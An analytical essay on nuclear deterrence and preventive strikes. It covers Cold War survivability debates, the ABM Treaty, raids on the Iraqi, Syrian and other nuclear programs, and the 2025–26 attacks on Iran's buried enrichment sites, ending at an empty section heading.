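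In *Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), from War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, Gilpatric recalled that the administration wanted the speech to show the Soviet Union that it would not back down over Berlin, and to persuade NATO allies to strengthen their conventional forces. The military history website Weapons and Warfare reports that American officials also briefed allies with pictures, expecting Soviet spies to pick up the news. The Soviet Communist Party was holding a congress at the time, and it moved up a speech by the defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, to 23 October so that he could reply.

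The boasts had given Khrushchev some prestige, but they had also helped Americans who wanted more missiles. Exposing the boasts did not end the American buildup. Gilpatric recalled that the Air Force first wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles and later asked for 2,000, and that the administration settled on 1,000. The Soviet force was still small, and the United States now knew it. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to correct this imbalance.

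### Survivability that a rival has secretly defeated

Khrushchev knew he was bluffing, but a government can also sincerely believe it is resilient and be wrong, because a rival has found a weakness and kept quiet about it. The best example is the Soviet missile submarines of the 1960s. They were mobile and hidden, as Wohlstetter had recommended, but also noisy, and the United States followed them with underwater microphones and attack submarines. A spy ring later exposed this tracking. The Soviet Union then built quieter boats, as American leaders had feared, and according to Green and Long, the United States needed years to recover some of the tracking ability it had lost.

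*Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, by Long and Green, argues that the United States had important successes in tracking both submarines and mobile land-based missiles during and after the Cold War. A review published by ISSF, a forum for international security scholars, quotes their main claim that American intelligence was "far better than most knowledgeable experts have believed". Their evidence is about finding and targeting weapons, but a disarming strike would also have to destroy nearly all of them at about the same time. The United States never attempted such a strike, so the history shows that the Soviet force was more vulnerable than it looked, but not that a strike would have worked.

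If Soviet leaders had invited American admirals aboard a missile submarine in the 1960s, the admirals would have learned that it was real and capable. The visit would not have shown that the submarine could survive an attack, because the admirals' colleagues might have known where it was.

Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that survivability has become harder to achieve for everyone. *Counterforce* means attacking an enemy's weapons, as opposed to its cities. As Lieber and Press see it, greater accuracy has weakened hardening, and better sensors have weakened concealment. A standard formula shows why accuracy matters so much. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance L, and half of all warheads land within a distance A of the aiming point, the chance that one warhead succeeds is

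1 − 0.5^((L/A)²).

If L is 200 meters, the chance is 16 percent when A is 400 meters and 94 percent when A is 100 meters. Each time A halves, the owner would have to halve L to compensate, which means making the silo withstand roughly eight times as much blast pressure. A silo that was safe when its owner first showed it off can therefore become a good target even if it hasn't changed.

*New Era or New Error?*, an exchange that includes Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2018), discusses whether Lieber and Press are right about this. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter from a Japanese defense institute's symposium, describes optimists who think that a vulnerable arsenal would still deter, because an attacker would fear even a small chance of retaliation. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 20 missiles, and the outcomes are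 independent, there is still a 64 percent chance that at least one survives. An attacker has much less reason to fear leaving behind a single workshop in a centrifuge program, because a workshop, unlike a missile, could not destroy a city.

### Protecting weapons and protecting cities

Missile defenses can protect a country's weapons or its people. Many strategists came to think that protecting people was more dangerous, because it could lead a country to believe it could strike first and survive the retaliation.

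Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its rival can shoot down 100. If the country attacks with everything, 900 get through, so the defense is nearly useless. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 900 warheads on the ground, its defense can stop the 100 that remain. The first country therefore has reason to see a defense of its rival's cities as preparation for attack, whatever the rival intends. Interceptors that protect only missile silos don't have this effect, because they help the silos' owner retaliate but leave its cities as exposed as before.

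Bomb shelters can have a similar effect. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000. With strong shelters the attacker would need about 60, and with deep rock shelters perhaps more than a thousand. A retaliatory force that was adequate before the shelters were built might therefore become inadequate. Wohlstetter still thought some defense of cities was worthwhile, because if a war began by accident it might mean 120 million survivors instead of 50 million.

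The United States tried to make the distinction visible. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), McNamara warned that a heavy nationwide anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defense would drive the Soviet Union to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. He instead announced a lighter system, Sentinel. In March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would begin at two Minuteman bases, and moved the sites away from major cities.

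Nixon explained in the White House's *Press Conference No. 4* (1969) why Safeguard would defend missiles rather than cities. He said that even the best city defense he could foresee would leave 30 to 40 million Americans dead in a full attack, and that building one would be "more provocative" because it would make an American first strike more believable. A missile defense did not have to be nearly perfect, as a city defense did, because it only had to save enough missiles to make an enemy think twice. He expected the Soviet Union to see that Safeguard was purely defensive. At a National Security Council meeting that month, however, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard noted that the public statement put defense against China first and protecting the retaliatory force second, according to the record in Foreign Relations of the United States.

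In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, usually called the ABM Treaty. Both countries agreed to keep their people vulnerable by prohibiting nationwide defenses. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they could not grow into a regional shield. So that each country could verify the other's compliance, the treaty also prohibited both from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding relevant evidence from them.

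The treaty only roughly followed the distinction between weapons and cities. It allowed the Soviet Union to keep its existing defense of Moscow, though 100 interceptors could not have stopped a large retaliation. According to the National Security Archive, Congress refused to pay for a site around Washington, and in 1974 the two countries cut the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its Moscow site, and the United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota.

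The treaty also restricted defenses that would only have protected weapons, since their radars and interceptors could become part of a wider system. OTA found that adding interceptors to the MX shelters could have doubled the number of warheads the Soviet Union needed to attack them. Each interceptor unit would have been hidden in a shelter near a missile and fired only at the warhead aimed at that missile's shelter. Because the Soviet Union could not tell which shelter held the missile, it would have had to aim two warheads at every one. To build such a system, the United States would have had to amend or leave the treaty. It left in June 2002 and within days, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, began work on a missile defense site in Alaska that the treaty had prohibited.

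## Which nuclear programs were attacked and which were spared

No country has tried to disarm a nuclear power with a surprise strike, so the Cold War offers no direct evidence on whether publicizing an arsenal's ability to survive a strike prevents attacks. Programs that have not yet produced a bomb offer better evidence, because governments have bombed several of them and planned raids on others that they never carried out.

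### Counting raids and plans for raids

The main statistical evidence is the study of actual and considered attacks that Fuhrmann and Kreps began after Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. According to Cohen's *How nuclear proliferation causes conflict*, they counted an attack as seriously considered only if a leader or cabinet-level official authorized one that never happened, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private. Contingency plans that never got beyond the military staff would not qualify.

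The number of attacks depends heavily on the definition. Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Attacking the Atom*, analyze 16 between 1942 and 2007. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief from International Security, counts only three campaigns aimed specifically at a nuclear program: the Allied attacks on a Norwegian heavy water plant in the Second World War, and Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Most of the others happened during wars that had other causes. Iraq, for example, repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr power plant in the 1980s as part of a broader campaign against economic and industrial targets. The two Israeli strikes were the only peacetime attacks up to 2012.

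Attacks that were seriously considered but not carried out were about as common. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes seven pairs of countries where this happened before 2000. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. The United States considered attacking China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994, and South Korea considered raiding North Korea in 1991. The Soviet Union asked for American help against South Africa's program in the 1970s. India and Pakistan each considered attacking the other in the 1980s.

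This list is open to dispute, and with so few cases, the choice of which to include can change the results. When Bas and Coe reused the data, they dropped Pakistan's plan because Pakistan intended it only as retaliation for an Indian raid. They also dropped American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, which they regarded as punishment for defying the settlement of the Gulf War.

### What made an attack more likely

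Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear program, or consider attacking it, when they had fought its owner before, when the owner was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. All three conditions make a future bomb look more threatening. Israel had fought Iraq in 1948 and 1973 but had never fought a major war with Algeria, whose nuclear program it did not attack. Every country without nuclear weapons whose program was attacked was undemocratic, although several democracies also built bombs or considered building them.

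Earlier fighting seems to raise the risk of an attack, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the increase is moderate or enormous. Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. Other researchers got the same result when they reran the data in 2020, but rerunning the data doesn't test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases correctly.

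Fear of retaliation did not seem to hold attackers back in this study, and the results provide little more support for deterrence by denial. Fuhrmann argues that attackers should care about their chance of success, which falls as the number of facilities rises, but he notes that many such practical factors had no statistically significant effect.

These results don't rule out either kind of deterrence. If a defense secretary argues for a raid and the president rejects it for fear of retaliation, the threat has worked. But the case looks like a failure of deterrence if the analyst counts considered raids together with actual ones. The statistics also can't easily capture what an attacker believed about a program at the time, which matters more for disclosure than how well protected the program was.

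The Syrian reactor allows a more direct comparison, because two governments considered bombing the same building. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to destroy it in 2007. Bush later wrote that this would have been "no sweat" for the air force, but that bombing a country without warning would cause a severe political backlash. He declined, and Israel bombed the reactor itself. The reactor was equally exposed to both countries, so its lack of resilience can't explain why only Israel attacked. Israel felt more threatened and accepted more risk, though Bush may also have expected Israel to act if he didn't.

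Bas and Coe instead find that a program's progress, and what foreign intelligence knows about it, explain most outcomes, because attackers prefer to wait until a bomb seems close. They count a program as close if American intelligence thought it could succeed within four years. But they assume nobody thought Iraq was that close in 1981 or Syria in 2007, since neither had finished building a suitable reactor. The two peacetime strikes are therefore poor examples of attackers waiting until a bomb seems close.

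### Whether the attacks slowed the programs

In their companion study, Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the peacetime attacks delayed the targeted programs only modestly. Wartime attacks achieved less, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

The Norwegian plant shows how much effort even a single exposed target can require. Germany had chosen heavy water, which contains a heavier type of hydrogen, to control the reaction in its experimental reactors, and the plant was its only source. British commandos failed to reach it in 1942. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it, which set production back a few months. Germany then tried to move the remaining heavy water and equipment out of Norway, but saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them. Because Germany had no second plant, the Allies could keep attacking the same target until they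 succeeded.

Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the strikes that delayed a program came well before the target was close to a bomb. A program may be most exposed to attack early on, because it has few trained people and often only one important building, and so little resilience to reveal. Once its owner has several plants and a skilled workforce, an attack will delay the program less.

The International Security brief suggests that countries' responses to attacks follow a similar pattern. A state with only a small research program may decide that rebuilding costs too much. A state that can already make its own nuclear material may rebuild quickly and try harder to get a bomb, partly to prevent another attack. The brief presents this as a plausible hypothesis, which a handful of cases can't confirm.

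### Six programs compared

The table compares the programs as they looked to a potential attacker at the time. The ratings for resilience and retaliation are rough judgments.

| Program | Openness | Visible resilience | Ability to retaliate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Inspected by the IAEA, with French engineers on site | Very low: one main reactor | Limited, since Iraq was at war with Iran | Israel destroyed the reactor |
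| Syria, 2007 | Secret | Very low: one reactor, not yet running | Some: missiles that could reach Israel | Israel destroyed the reactor, and Syria did not retaliate |
| China, early 1960s | Closed to foreigners | Moderate: several plants | High: a large army near American allies | The United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964 |
| North Korea, 1994 | Partly inspected | Low: known plants concentrated at Yongbyon | Very high: artillery within range of Seoul | The United States planned a strike, then reached an agreement |
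| Pakistan, 1982–87 | Not inspected | Low: one main enrichment plant, at Kahuta | High: a large army, and aircraft that could hit Indian nuclear sites | India considered several strikes but carried out none |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Partly inspected | High: buried and dispersed plants | High: missiles and allied militias | Attacked in 2025 and 2026 |

Openness did not protect Iraq's Osirak reactor from Israel. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes and the IAEA inspected it, which amounted to fairly thorough reassurance disclosure. Yet Prime Minister Menachem Begin said after the raid that Iraq would have used it to build bombs and destroy Israel. Fuhrmann argues that rivals who have fought before tend to assume the worst, and that Iraq's hostile statements about Israel made this more likely. Syria kept its reactor secret, but Israel found it and attacked it too.

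North Korea's Yongbyon and Pakistan's Kahuta were spared, although both sites were known and each contained most of what its country's program was thought to depend on. This suggests that something other than visible resilience protected them. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation, and a raid would probably have started a war. Pakistan had also prepared to retaliate against India's own nuclear plants.

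China is harder to classify. American officials discussed sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants and even using tactical nuclear weapons, so they evidently thought some form of attack might work. Fuhrmann reports that they held back partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. The Soviet Union also considered striking China's nuclear sites during a border conflict in 1969, after China had the bomb, but did not attack.

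Fuhrmann reports that the governments in these cases held back because they worried about war, condemnation or political backlash. None of the reported reasons is that the program would survive a strike. This is some evidence against denial as the main explanation, but it isn't strong, because a program that looked impossible to destroy might never have reached the cabinet as a target, leaving no decision to explain.

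### Iraq after Osirak

Iranian aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, and caused minor damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Advocates of preventive strikes have cited the Israeli raid as a success ever since, because it removed what most outsiders regarded as the center of Iraq's program.

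Using newly available Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no nuclear weapons program when Osirak was raided in 1981. The raid prompted Iraq to start one in secret, but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical path. The program was very inefficient, but by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

According to International Security, Iraq wanted to gain experience at the reactor that it could later use at an uninspected one, though it did not intend to make plutonium for weapons there. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* reports that the IAEA later judged that its inspections would have detected any diversion of material. It also quotes Braut-Hegghammer's description of Iraq's pursuit of a weapons capability before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized".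 Saddam Hussein had not yet given the effort a proper budget or organization. Scientists who wanted a weapons program then used the raid to persuade him to support one.

Whether the strike brought an Iraqi bomb closer depends on what Saddam would have done without it. Suppose the plutonium route would have taken six years from the decision to build a weapon, while the route Iraq actually took needed ten. Starting in 1981, Iraq would then have reached the threshold in 1991. Without the strike, it would have got there sooner only if Saddam had decided to build a bomb before 1985. If he had decided later or never, the strike sped Iraq up. The six years are only an illustration, but any realistic figure leaves the same uncertainty, because nobody can observe what Saddam would have decided.

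The 1981 raid led Iraq to shift from one large reactor, which foreigners had built and inspected, to developing ways to enrich uranium at hidden sites. One method was electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses magnets to bend the paths of charged uranium atoms. The lighter atoms curve more sharply, so collectors can catch them separately. Iraq also worked on centrifuges. The program was now dispersed and hidden, but Iraq did not use either feature to deter anyone. It told its enemies nothing about the new sites, and outsiders who believed the raid had solved the problem had less reason to look for them.

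During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear facilities and heavily damaged some, including the research center at Tuwaitha near Baghdad. But most of the bombs were unguided, and many missed. Secrecy protected other sites, because American planners did not know they existed or where they were. The Zaafaraniyah plant, part of the electromagnetic enrichment program, survived largely intact.

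The United States fired cruise missiles at Zaafaraniyah in January 1993. Fuhrmann writes that this significantly curtailed Iraq's enrichment program, but Bas and Coe say the plant was already inactive and under inspectors' seal. If Bas and Coe are right, the inspections that Iraq had to accept after losing the war did more to stop the program than the strike did.

Dispersal and concealment thus helped protect Iraq's nuclear program but did not deter an attack. Revealing the hidden sites in 1990 would probably not have deterred one either, because the American-led coalition went to war over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and would have fought even if Iraq had no nuclear program. An attacker already committed to a war for other reasons suffers little additional political damage from bombing nuclear sites, so it has less reason to care whether some of them would survive.

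### North Korea in 1994

The crisis over North Korea began when the IAEA found irregularities in the country's account of its nuclear work and asked for special inspections. North Korea announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States drew up a plan to bomb Yongbyon. William Perry, the defense secretary, later wrote that American officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop" the program.

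North Korea's plutonium program depended on a reactor and a reprocessing plant for chemically separating plutonium from used fuel. Both stood above ground at Yongbyon, in a complex that inspectors had visited and satellites could photograph. A raid could have destroyed North Korea's means of making more plutonium, which would have taken years to rebuild. North Korea had declared two larger reactors to the IAEA, one at Yongbyon and one at Taechon, but neither was finished. The enrichment plant that it revealed to Hecker in 2010 did not yet exist.

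The main obstacle to a raid was North Korea's ability to retaliate against South Korea. North Korea had stationed thousands of guns and rocket launchers near the border, which is only about 50 kilometers from Seoul. In March 1994 a North Korean negotiator had threatened to turn the city into a sea of fire. American officials expected that even a limited strike could lead to full war. In the strike inequality, p and D were high, but C was enormous.

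Although Yongbyon was exposed, a raid there might have missed some plutonium. The irregularities concerned plutonium that North Korea might already have separated, and it could have hidden a few kilograms almost anywhere. This possible concealment may have been a reason not to strike. But the hidden plutonium would have been enough for only a small number of bombs at most, and a successful raid would still have stopped a much larger program.

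It's also unclear whether fear of retaliation would have been enough to prevent an attack. In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, which froze North Korea's plutonium program, so President Clinton never had to choose between war and a growing North Korean arsenal. The case shows that a program with little visible resilience can survive when its owner can threaten great harm, but the deal was part of the reason this one survived.

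### Why the record cannot settle the question

There are too few peacetime attacks to reveal a pattern reliably. Bas and Coe test one of their hypotheses on 22 separate periods of nuclear development. Suppose half of the programs had visible resilience and half did not, and that resilience made no difference to attackers. The chance that two attacks, chosen at random, would both fall on programs without it is

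(11/22) × (10/21) = 0.24.

Even a perfect match between exposure and attack would thus occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The match is also no longer perfect, because Iran's buried plants have been attacked.

Successful deterrence may also leave no record. If a program looks so well protected that no minister proposes a raid, historians will find no plan or debate, and the case will look the same as one in which nobody felt threatened. Recent cases are also hard to study because governments keep their deliberations secret for decades. Bas and Coe included American or Israeli plans against Iran in 2003 and 2005 only tentatively, since hardly any official documents were available.

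Resilience is also hard to separate from a country's general strength. A large state with advanced industry can build several plants, bury them and train many engineers, but it can usually afford missiles and a strong army too. *Replication Data for: Unfair Fights* describes research that finds the risk of preventive conflict is greatest when a dominant power faces a weak but rising one. Weak states are less able to protect a program and less able to retaliate, so more frequent attacks on them don't show which weakness mattered.

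The program itself can add to the threat of retaliation. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* is about how nuclear programs can deter before they have produced a weapon. If enough of a program would survive a raid to build a bomb soon afterward, the attacker has to fear both a failed raid and revenge from a nuclear-armed enemy. The same hidden plant then deters by denial and by punishment, and better data on the plant would not separate the two effects.

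Cohen also objects that the few preventive strikes on nuclear facilities would have happened even without the nuclear programs. This seems more plausible for raids during the Iran–Iraq War than for Osirak or the Syrian reactor, where Israel attacked little else. But if he is right about even some of the cases, the strikes are weaker evidence of what protects a nuclear program than their number suggests.

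The most informative case would be a country that had openly shown a resilient program, faced a powerful and hostile rival, and had little ability to retaliate. If such a country were not attacked, denial would be the most likely reason. None of the six programs fits. Iraq in 1981 and Syria had almost no resilience to show. Yongbyon and Kahuta were vulnerable, but North Korea and Pakistan had strong armies. China and Iran had some resilience but could also retaliate. Iraq came closest in 1991, when its enemies were far stronger and much of its program was hidden, but it had not revealed that resilience, and its enemies were at war with it over Kuwait.

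## Why Iran's buried and dispersed sites were attacked anyway

Iran is the closest example of a country that told its enemies bombing would not work and was bombed anyway. In 2009 it told the IAEA in writing that it was building a protected enrichment plant so that an attack would not interrupt its work. American aircraft bombed that plant in June 2025, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much longer war against Iran.

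### A plant for use after a raid

Iran's Fordow plant lies inside a mountain about 20 kilometers north of Qom. Iran kept it secret until other governments had found it. On 21 September 2009, Iran sent the IAEA a vague letter about a new pilot plant. According to the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), the United States, Britain and France gave the agency detailed evidence on 24 September, and their leaders announced the discovery the next day. At a White House briefing on 25 September, an American official said that the United States had known about the plant for several years and that Iran had recently learned the plant was no longer secret.

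Iran then explained the plant's purpose in a letter quoted in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), a report dated 16 November. Iran wrote that its main enrichment plant, at Natanz, was among the targets threatened with attack, so it had chosen a protected site for a "contingency enrichment plant" to ensure that enrichment "shall not be suspended in the case of any military attack". None of the North Koreans Hecker quoted said anything as direct about Yongbyon.

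Iran revealed the plant's resilience in the letter, but it also needed an innocent excuse for having hidden the plant. American officials did not accept the excuse, pointing out that 3,000 centrifuges made no commercial sense but could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb or two a year. Iran also tried to offer reassurance by letting inspectors into every part of the plant on 26 and 27 October. They took photographs and samples and found that no centrifuges had arrived yet. Even so, the IAEA reported that it was less confident that Iran had no other hidden plants, because Iran had declared this one late.

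Fordow was a backup that still depended partly on Natanz. Iran told the inspectors that it would assemble Fordow's centrifuges at Natanz, so a raid on Natanz would also have made Fordow harder to repair. In November 2009 Iran announced plans for ten more enrichment plants, which would have dispersed the program much further. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* argued that if Iran built them, the main danger would shift from secret production to rapidly producing bomb material at known plants during a crisis. By June 2025, Iran was operating only three enrichment plants, two at Natanz and one at Fordow.

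### Sixteen years under observation

Once other governments found Fordow, its main protection was its depth. Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025) puts the depth at some 300 feet (about 90 meters), roughly four times the greatest depth Raas and Long gave for the halls at Natanz.

On 26 June 2025, General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the American response in remarks transcribed in *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025), published by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). The agency specializes in deeply buried targets. In 2009 it assigned an officer to study Fordow, and he and a colleague spent more than 15 years on it. They watched the digging and studied the rock, the waste material, the ventilation shafts and the electrical systems. They realized that the United States had no weapon that could destroy the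 plant, and worked with industry on one that could, the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound penetrating bomb that only the B-2 bomber drops. Testing included hundreds of shots and drops of full-size bombs on realistic targets.

Caine's account supports the view that Fordow's depth gave the United States a specification to meet, though it simplifies the history a little, because the Pentagon had started developing the bomb before 2009. But Iran's own disclosures probably added little to that specification. Foreign governments had already given the IAEA extensive details of Fordow's design, which matched what inspectors saw in October 2009. Satellites or spies could have observed most of what Caine listed while Iran was digging, whatever Iran told the IAEA. Even outsiders found candidate sites in satellite images within days of the announcement, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

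It's harder to say whether the depth deterred an attack in the meantime. It must have mattered in the first few years, when the United States had no suitable bomb. But the Air Force received its first GBU-57s in 2011, and the United States had other reasons for restraint over the next 14 years. Iran was negotiating for some of that time, a 2015 agreement stopped enrichment at Fordow for several years, and Iran could retaliate with missiles and through its allies. The depth probably protected Iran for some years, but nobody can say how many. Long had warned that a rival deterred in a crisis might come back two years later with a countermeasure, and the United States had far longer than that to prepare one for Fordow.

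### The strikes of June 2025

Israel, one of Iran's two attackers, started the war on 13 June 2025 without a bomb able to reach Fordow's halls. The plant's depth limited what Israel could achieve but did not stop it from attacking, perhaps because Israeli leaders expected American help.

The United States joined in on 22 June. Its bombers dropped 12 penetrating bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz, according to PBS's *Pentagon lays out details about military tactics used in U.S. strikes*. Navy cruise missiles hit Isfahan, where Iran had a network of tunnels and a uranium conversion plant.

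The planners aimed six bombs at each of Fordow's two ventilation shafts, so they did not have to break through 90 meters of solid rock. The depth of the halls therefore mattered less than how well Iran had protected the shafts. Iran had covered them with concrete a few days earlier, which suggests that it knew they were a weak point, but Caine said that the planners knew the dimensions of the caps. At each shaft, the first bomb was to remove the cap and the next four were to fall through the opening into the plant, with the sixth as a spare. Blast and pressure then spread through the open tunnels.

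Caine said that every bomb at Fordow had hit its intended target, but he left the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies. Early assessments differed widely.

| Source | Date | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | June 2025 | "Obliteration" |
| Leaked report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency | 24 June 2025 | A delay of a few months |
| Iranian officials | June 2025 | At first "quite superficial" damage, later "significant and serious" damage |
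| US Defense Department | 2 July 2025 | A delay of about two years |

The estimates partly measure different things, since a wrecked centrifuge hall may take years to replace but delay a bomb by less time. By November 2025 the physical damage was clearer. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) describes one of the three operating plants as completely destroyed and the others as at least badly damaged. The destroyed one, a pilot plant at Natanz, was above ground.

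### The missing uranium

Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. This stock mattered more than most of the centrifuges because Iran had already done nearly all the work of enriching it to weapons grade. By the formula for separative work, enriching uranium from 60 to 90 percent takes about 2.2 units per kilogram of product if the leftovers contain 20 percent uranium-235, compared with about 200 units when starting from natural uranium.

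The stock could therefore yield about 250 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for ten bombs at 25 kilograms each. A set of 200 centrifuges could produce the first 25 kilograms in under four weeks if they performed as well as North Korea claimed its machines did in 2010. Iran would still have to set up the centrifuges, turn the uranium into metal and build a weapon. But as long as the stock survived, Iran could finish the enrichment in a small hidden hall.

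Iran did not allow inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. On 2 February 2026 it told the IAEA that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). The agency replied four days later that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. On 27 February it reported that Iran had stored some of its 60 percent enriched uranium in those tunnels, the first time it had said where any of it was stored (The Financial Express' *Iran stored highly enriched uranium at underground site, IAEA report says*). But the agency could not say how much uranium Iran still had or where it was, The Journal reported the same day (*UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*).

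Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day Israel attacked. In November 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* judged that Iran had meant to put the plant inside the tunnel complex. If Iran hoped the declaration would discourage a raid, it came too late, because Israel was about to attack and no inspector had confirmed that the plant was more than an empty hall.

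### The war of 2026

The war that began on 28 February 2026 was only partly about the nuclear program. American and Israeli forces attacked targets across Iran, and the United States used cruise missiles and three types of heavy bomber. In June, Shafaq News reported that after three months of war the IAEA had made no major change to its overall assessment of the program. This is weak evidence that the bombing had achieved little, because the IAEA could not inspect the sites. The agency still warned that the uranium it could not verify would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

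That month the two governments also negotiated an initial deal to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) says that it required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver. Diluting the uranium would have reduced the danger more than bombing a centrifuge hall, because it would have undone most of the enrichment. But the deal left the nuclear dispute open. On 7 August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that, according to experts, the main sites were badly damaged but Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for up to ten bombs.

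By then, attention had turned to Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz that outside analysts generally think is deeper than Fordow. Israeli intelligence believed that Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges there in the fall of 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. *What is Pickaxe Mountain* (Yeung, 2026) reported on 22 July that Israel thought part of the enriched uranium was there too. Neither claim has been independently confirmed. If the first is right, Iran saved many centrifuges from the 2025 strikes or made new ones within months, and either would help it rebuild.

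Satellite images show only what happens outside. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*, citing CNN, described repairs at Pickaxe Mountain and the Parchin military site, but none at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan. On 9 September, *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) reported that Iran had done more building at Pickaxe Mountain in 2026 than at any earlier time. A day later Grossi, the IAEA's director, said that images showed movement around the complex but that inspectors did not know what was happening inside (Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026)). Iran seems to have given up on its damaged plants for now and to be focusing on the deeper one at Pickaxe Mountain.

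As of the IAEA's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, inspectors had still not returned to any site bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, and they could not account for the highly enriched uranium. Grossi said in March that he believed a significant amount of it was in the Isfahan tunnels.

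### What the attackers judged differently

In terms of the strike inequality, Iran's tunnels were meant to reduce the delay an attacker could expect, and they seem to have done so. The American estimates of a few months to two years are well below the four years that The Iran Project said in 2012 American strikes might gain. If the prospect of a short delay were enough to deter an attack, the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate should have discouraged the United States from going back to war, but the second war began eight months after the first American strikes.

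Iran and its attackers probably disagreed more about how much harm the attackers would suffer. By June 2025 the retaliation that The Iran Project had expected looked much less dangerous. Israel had damaged Iran's air defenses in October 2024 and killed most of the leadership of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally. Syria's government, which was friendly to Iran, had fallen in December 2024. Iran's missiles killed people in Israel during the June war, but its attack on an air base in Qatar, in reply to the American strikes, killed nobody. American leaders could reasonably have concluded that bombing Iran was less dangerous than earlier governments had feared.

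Iran's retaliation did much more harm in 2026. Iran attacked targets in Israel and across the Gulf states, including Amazon data centers, and the June deal had to provide for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. In February, its attackers had either not believed Iran could do such serious harm or thought the attack was worth the risk. Iran's restrained response to the Americans in 2025 may have made the threat harder to believe.

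The attackers also put a high value on short delays. Israel's leaders had long described an Iranian bomb as a threat to the country's existence, and a government that believes this may think even a six-month delay is worth a war. Iran could not change that belief by proving that its tunnels were deep. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which has few civilian uses, probably made each month of delay seem more valuable.

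The attackers' readiness to strike again made a short delay even more acceptable. They returned a third of the way through the delay if the June 2025 strikes set Iran back by two years, or after it had ended if the strikes set Iran back by a few months. On 21 July 2026, more than a year after declaring the program obliterated, Trump said the United States would bomb Pickaxe Mountain as well, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). Caine had warned in 2025 that other DTRA staff were studying other targets with the same patience.

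Each strike can make the next one harder to aim, an effect the simple inequality leaves out. Before June 2025, inspectors could visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium. Since then the attackers have had to rely on satellites, spies and guesswork. They can keep bombing tunnel entrances, but they may not know whether the uranium is still inside.

### How far the case counts against resilience

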